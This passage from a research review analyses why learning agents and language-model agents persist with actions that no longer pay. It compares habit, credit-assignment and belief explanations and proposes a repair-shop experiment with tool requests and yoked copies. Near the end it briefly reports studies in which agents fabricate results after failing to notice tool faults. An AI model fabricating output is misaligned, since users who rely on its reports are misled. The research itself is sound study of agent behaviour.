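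For an outcome that either happens or does not, the score equals (1 − *p*) × |ΔP|, where *p* is the share of steps on which the agent takes the action. Suppose a toy moves with probability 0.8 after a kick and 0.2 otherwise. An agent that kicks half of the time scores 0.3 for a kick. If the toy starts moving with probability 0.8 regardless, the score falls to zero once the agent has learned the new distributions, whereas an ordinary reward for movement would not fall. But an agent that kicks 99 per cent of the time scores only 0.006 even while kicking works, because its baseline consists almost entirely of kicks. The advantage in policy-gradient methods has the same limitation.

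Xu and Triesch tested the score on a simulated infant lying under a mobile. For the first five simulated minutes, the infant was not connected to the mobile. An invisible rope then tied one limb to it for 15 minutes and was removed for the last five. For comparison, other agents received rewards for how far the mobile travelled or how much its image changed. The infant learned to move the tied limb with all three rewards.

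In a noisy condition, a random force of 40 newtons pushed the mobile throughout, so the movement rewards were high and erratic in every phase. Only agents with the influence score learned to move the correct limb. Xu and Triesch conclude that detecting one's own influence requires causal inference instead of correlation. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the random force did not affect the infant's kicks and so added noise but no misleading correlation between kicks and movement. With enough experience, a learner that averaged the movement after each action should also have identified the correct limb.

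Removing the rope in the noisy condition resembles the mouse version of contingency degradation, because the mobile keeps moving but the kicks no longer contribute. When Xu and Triesch added a reward for surprise, meaning the error in the agent's prediction, the infant briefly kicked more after the rope disappeared, an increase psychologists call an extinction burst. It kicked more because its prediction error reflected the change. Persistence immediately after a break therefore does not prove that an agent has failed to detect the break, although here the designers produced the burst by making surprise rewarding.

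### Measuring the prior

An observer who can choose the prior freely can call almost any persistence reasonable. The tool example limits this freedom somewhat. Suppose an agent has seen 20 failures in a row and still thinks the tool is more likely to be working than broken. If the tool normally works 30 per cent of the time, the agent's prior probability of a break must have been below about 1 in 1,250, which is believable. If the tool normally works 95 per cent of the time, the prior must have been below about 1 in 10^26. But the observer could still call the agent's persistence reasonable by supposing that it expects long temporary outages.

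Experimenters therefore have to measure the prior separately from the persistence they want to explain. Gershman and colleagues partly meet this requirement by using the same α for most of their simulations. But they set α to zero for young rats and rats with damage to the hippocampus, and their evidence for that choice is largely the behaviour it reproduces.

Another way to test the explanation is to vary the agent's experience, since an agent that has seen contingencies break before should expect it to happen again. An earlier reversal may have had an effect in Molinero and colleagues' experiments, which would fit this idea but would not measure the prior probability of a break. With a language model, an experimenter could ask a separate copy, before any failure, how likely the tool is to break and how often it normally works. The experimenter could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how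 many visible failures the agent should tolerate. If the agent continues far beyond that number when further attempts carry a penalty, its stated beliefs do not explain its persistence.

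## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

An agent's stated beliefs mainly help test one explanation of persistence, that the agent has not taken the change into account. Habit, credit errors and a lack of learning pressure need separate tests. All four explanations often predict the same behaviour, so an experiment can tell them apart only where their predictions differ.

### The correspondence criterion

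In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) turn this requirement into a standard for claims that a machine shares a psychological process with people. Their correspondence criterion requires researchers to name the theory they are testing and its rivals, and then choose interventions for which these theories predict different results, because a result that all the theories predict is not evidence for any of them.

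These experiments are modelled on the dispute over whether helplessness is learned, as the original account held, or is the default, as the revised account holds. For decades the two accounts predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues separated them in 2005 by silencing the ventral medial prefrontal cortex of rats while the rats ended shocks by turning a wheel. The original account gives no reason to expect a later effect from the silencing, because rats with control learn nothing harmful. On the revised account, animals with control use this region to suppress their passivity, so rats should become passive when it is silenced. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

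Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn from text that describes habits and helplessness. A model might persist after long training simply because people and animals do so in that text. For behaviour trained into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the same model before that training, with the training history described in its input. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment cannot distinguish an effect of training from an effect of the description. If it behaves differently, the experimenter must still show that the told copy can use such a description on another task.

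Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, but none did so conclusively. Two language models coded the studies, and no human coder checked their work.

The criterion concerns human processes, so it fits some of the four explanations of persistence better than others. Habit and false belief are rival psychological theories, but a lack of learning pressure is an effect of the training procedure. Schulz and Scheuber would have researchers rule out such an effect before comparing agents with people. The reasoning about rival predictions still applies to both kinds of explanation.

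### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it acted alone. In the first four rows, the action carries no penalty, but the agent has other things to do and will gradually stop taking an action if it sees no advantage in it. In the remaining rows, the action carries a small penalty, and the entries show how a further change would alter persistence under free outcomes.

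| Test | Habit | Credit error | Unmodeled change | No learning pressure | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free outcomes at a matched rate | Persists | Persists | Persists | Persists | No |
| Action without effect, while another action pays | Persists for a time | Fades | Stops after enough visible failures | Declines | Only in speed |
| Omission | Persists for a time | Fades | Stops after enough visible failures | Declines faster | Only in speed |
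| All rewards stopped | Persists for a time | Fades | Stops after enough visible failures | Persists | Yes, in pairs |
| Break announced in words | No change at first | No change | Persistence ends | No change | Yes |
| Higher action cost | Little change at first | Ends above a threshold | Ends above a threshold | Declines in proportion to the cost | Yes, except for the two thresholds |
| Longer earlier training | Lasts longer, up to a limit | Little change | Usually lasts longer | Lasts longer | Hardly: three agree |
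| Context cleared | No change | No change | May end or return | No change | Yes, for one explanation |
| Agent asked whether the action works | Correct answer | Depends on the learner | Wrong answer | No prediction | Partly |
| Default policy ablated | Persistence falls | No change | No change | No change | Yes |

Giving an artificial agent free outcomes, as in the classic animal test, can show that it failed to adapt, but cannot by itself show why. The agent could keep acting for any of four reasons. A habit does not depend on what the action now produces. A credit error persists because rewards still follow the action. An agent with outdated beliefs still gets the usual result each time it acts. A learner that earns the same whether or not it acts has no reason to change.

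If the action stops earning reward while another still earns it, the difference in reward pushes the learner away from the first action. Omission, where taking the action prevents a reward, widens that difference. If the agent was wrongly crediting the action with free rewards, those rewards no longer follow it. If the agent had an outdated belief that the action works, visible failures correct the belief. Every explanation therefore predicts that the agent will eventually take the action less often, though a saturated policy may change slowly enough to look like a habit.

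Stopping all rewards is more useful because it puts no pressure on the learner. If the action persists, that suggests either a habit or this lack of pressure. The simplest policy-gradient rule is an exception because it makes no update without reward, so it also preserves earlier credit errors. The habit entries follow Miller and colleagues' model, in which repetition alone builds habits. In Perez and Dickinson's model, a habit depends on rewards that closely follow the action, so it fades in rows two to four, as a credit error does.

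Announcing the new reward probabilities changes an agent's beliefs without changing the strength of a habit, the credit already assigned or the average update. If agents that read the announcement stop acting and others continue, an outdated belief was at least part of the reason the others continued. But any message about a tool may prompt a language model to stop using it. The announcement should therefore state only the new probabilities, and a comparison group should read an equally long message about something irrelevant.

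Raising the penalty for acting distinguishes explanations by how the agent's rate of acting declines. If an agent keeps acting only because its reward is the same whether or not it acts, even a small penalty makes acting less rewarding than not acting, and doubling the penalty doubles the speed of the decline. An agent that wrongly believes a call adds 0.8 points should keep calling at a penalty of 0.3 points and stop at 0.9. An agent whose stored value for an action is mistakenly high has a similar threshold. A habit built by repetition does not respond to the penalty, although the goal-directed part of the agent may eventually override it.

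Longer training is the traditional test for habit, but it separates these explanations poorly because it also saturates a policy, and a long stable history makes a break seem less likely. A credit error depends more on current coincidences.

Clearing the context means starting a new conversation with nothing carried over, including any notes the agent has saved. Persistence should end if it came from an outdated belief based on earlier successes in the conversation, but it should return if the evidence of the break was in the cleared context. This test cannot distinguish between habits, credit errors and saturation, because all three are in the weights.

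If an agent, when asked, correctly says that an action doesn't work but keeps taking it, that counts against an outdated belief as the explanation. A wrong answer is less informative because a credit error could also produce it, as may have happened with the people who kept pressing in Molinero and colleagues' experiments. However, a policy-gradient learner can strengthen a useless action without forming any belief about it.

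Removing a default policy should reduce only persistence that comes from habit. To rule out saturation, the experimenter should remove the default just as the link between action and reward is broken, so that agents with and without it start with the same probability of acting.

### A proposed experiment with two tools

No published experiment appears to have used reward to train a deep reinforcement learner or language-model agent to act for an outcome, then added free deliveries of that outcome. The nearest cases are the two-network agent of Moskovitz and colleagues, whose action stopped producing reward, and the yoked copies of Schulz, which had learned their answer by imitation. The following untried design would test this.

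A language-model agent runs a repair shop. In every round, one customer needs a battery and another needs a cable, and the agent has a separate tool for requesting each. The agent earns 1 point for each customer served and loses 0.1 for each request. At most one of each item arrives per round, and unused items do not carry over.

Both tools first work normally. Batteries then begin to arrive as often without a request as with one:

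| Condition | Battery, if requested | Battery, if not requested | Cable, if requested | Cable, if not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Free batteries | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Yoked copy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Free batteries reduce the contingency for batteries from 0.8 to zero. Requesting a battery is now worth 0.7 points and not requesting one is worth 0.8, so the agent should stop asking for batteries. It should keep asking for cables, because requesting a cable is still worth 0.7 points and not requesting one is worth nothing. A fall in both kinds of request would suggest a general disruption. Half of the agents get free cables instead of free batteries, in case the model treats the two items differently.

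An agent that requests a battery in every round would see no difference, because the delivery rate after a request stays at 0.8. Each tool is therefore unavailable in a random fifth of the rounds, before and after the change, so that the agent can see whether an item arrives without a request. A stock report at the end of the round lists deliveries but not their source.

Each agent with free batteries has a yoked copy that starts with identical weights and receives the same items in the same rounds, whatever the copy requests. If the first agent requests cables whenever it can, cables arrive in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of rounds. The copy's tools must be unavailable in different rounds from the first agent's, because otherwise cables would never arrive while the copy's cable tool was unavailable, and its requests would appear to matter. If the first agent keeps requesting cables and the copy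 stops, the difference comes from influence over the deliveries, because both receive the same items.

Another group reads an announcement that batteries now arrive with probability 0.8 whether or not the agent requests them. All the other groups, including one whose tools still work normally, read a message about new packaging.

The experiment has two versions. In the frozen version, reinforcement learning trains the agent to request each item in at least 99 per cent of available rounds, and some agents then train for four times as long. The weights then stay fixed while the agent plays 50 rounds with working tools and 100 after the break, with the full record in its input. The experimenter asks separate copies to estimate the chance of a battery with and without a request, so that the question does not affect the agents whose requests are counted. Another copy, the told copy, reads the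 training history instead of going through the training.

The battery tool is unavailable in about 20 of the 100 rounds after the break, so about 16 free batteries should arrive in those rounds. If an agent starts with a 5 per cent probability of a break and thinks that, without one, stray batteries arrive in 2 per cent of rounds with no request, one free battery raises the probability of a break to about 68 per cent and a second raises it to about 99 per cent. The agent should stop when this probability passes 87 per cent, so it should stop after two free batteries in a row.

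In the version with continued training, the agent sees only the current round, and a policy-gradient method keeps updating its weights, so it can adapt only through these updates. Rounds in which a tool is unavailable do not affect the updates for that tool. Training omits entropy bonuses and clipping, because either can change the request rate when all actions earn the same. Runs differ in the points deducted per request (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and in batch size (8 or 64 rounds). Some agents also have a default policy that copies their behaviour. The experimenter removes this policy from half of these agents at the break.

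Both versions should use at least 20 independently trained starting models. Copies of one starting model share its peculiarities, so they provide less independent evidence.

### Three possible results

Suppose first that, in the frozen version, agents with no announcement keep requesting batteries in 95 per cent of available rounds, while those that read it drop to 10 per cent. Both groups keep requesting cables. The separate copies without the announcement also say that a battery is unlikely to arrive without a request. This pattern would support the explanation that the agents hold an outdated belief, though not that the belief is reasonable. The record contains far more free batteries than a Bayesian would need to revise it, so the agents more likely failed to use the evidence.

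In a second pattern, both groups keep requesting batteries, but the separate copies correctly report that requests make no difference, so an outdated belief could hardly be the cause. The persistence would come from the weights, but testing the frozen version could not show whether it came from a habit component or from a policy that had never learned to act on such information. Greater persistence after longer training would not distinguish these explanations either. If the told copy stopped requesting batteries, it would at least be less likely that the persistence came from imitating descriptions in the training text.

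A lack of learning pressure predicts the third pattern, which comes from continued training. Battery requests do not change on average when they are free, decline when they carry a penalty of 0.1, and decline about three times as fast when the penalty is 0.3. For the saturated softmax policy in the earlier worked example, the larger penalty would cut the time to reach indifference from about 1,080 updates to 360. The numbers for a language model would differ, but their ratio should be similar. If agents in some runs instead keep requesting batteries despite the penalty, and larger batches prevent this, accidental credit is a better explanation. If requests decline faster after the default policy is removed, that would show that habit contributed in the agents that had such a policy.

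If agents without the announcement stop requesting batteries but not cables, they have adapted and there is no persistence to explain.

### What the earlier studies would need

The ablation by Moskovitz and colleagues is the clearest evidence for habit, since none of the other explanations predicts that removing a default policy reduces persistence. A stronger version would remove the policy only at the break and add free rewards while the action continued to earn reward. The results for the yoked copies in Schulz's first experiment fit the prediction for a learner that comes under pressure when an action is penalized. A more direct test of persistence would first use reward to establish the answer, then vary the penalty between groups. His second experiment had no penalty, but it also fixed the answers in advance, so it cannot show whether the copies would have persisted.

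The video-game agents that waited in a corner may have been repeating an accidentally rewarded action or using their position to predict when the reward would come. Varying the delay before the reward would make their position useless for predicting it. An agent that had learned to run to the corner only by accident might still do so, while one that used the run to time the reward would be less likely to.

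Experiments on faulty tools mostly test whether an agent detects a problem, not whether it keeps calling the tool over time. Kaynar and colleagues trace fabrication to faults that agents fail to notice, which fits a failure to model the change better than a habit of repeating the call. The faults in Kraishan's experiment were temporary, so calling the same tool again could be sensible. To tell these explanations apart, both experiments would need a fault that lasts through many opportunities to use the tool, and a group of agents that reads about the fault in advance.

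An agent may also repeat calls to diagnose the fault. One agent observed by Li and colleagues searched for "engineering" twice, removed the filter, received 42,619,384 unfiltered records and then tried "technology". The agent would look persistent if an experimenter only counted its calls to the search service, but it was changing its request. Experimenters should therefore count calls that could reveal the fault separately from calls that can no longer help.

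### Can the explanations combine?

A single agent may have several reasons to persist. Moskovitz and colleagues' agents probably did, since the ablation removed only part of the effect. An experimenter can separate the reasons by applying two interventions, first individually and then together. Suppose an agent makes 60 useless requests before stopping. An announcement reduces this to 35, removing a default policy reduces it to 40, and doing both reduces it to 15. The separate reductions of 25 and 20 add up to the combined reduction of 45, so the two causes appear to act independently.

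Causes can also depend on each other. A habit may keep an agent from ever waiting, so it never learns that the outcome is free, while its outdated belief gives it no reason to override the habit. If so, either intervention alone might reduce the 60 requests to 10. The two reductions of 50 would then add up to 100, more than the original 60, so the persistence could not be divided into a share due to habit and a share due to belief. Including rounds in which the tool is unavailable helps because they give the agent evidence that the outcome is now free, even if habit controls its choices whenever the tool is available.

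### Does "habit" mean anything in a single network?

A second objection is that an ordinary neural network may contain no separate habit mechanism. This problem also affects a test that Schulz and Scheuber propose for studying compulsive behaviour, which would silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. The agent should become sensitive to the value of the outcome again if excess habit caused the behaviour, but not if weak goal-directed control did. They acknowledge that the test requires components that an experimenter can tell apart, and that current networks rarely have them.

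In simulations of another task, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* reports that two networks split as expected, into a model-based control policy and a model-free default, only under carefully chosen settings. Under other settings, either network could show model-based, model-free or repetitive behaviour, so a network's name is weak evidence of what it does.

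The habit explanation can still be tested despite this objection. A habit need not occupy its own set of artificial neurons, but if the explanation is right, some intervention should weaken the practised action without affecting the agent's knowledge of outcomes or its ability to learn other actions. In the two-tool experiment, this intervention would reduce useless battery requests without impairing cable requests or the agent's estimates of the delivery probabilities. It should also have a larger effect after longer training. If no intervention has these effects, calling the behaviour a habit adds nothing to saying that training produced a policy and the policy has not changed.
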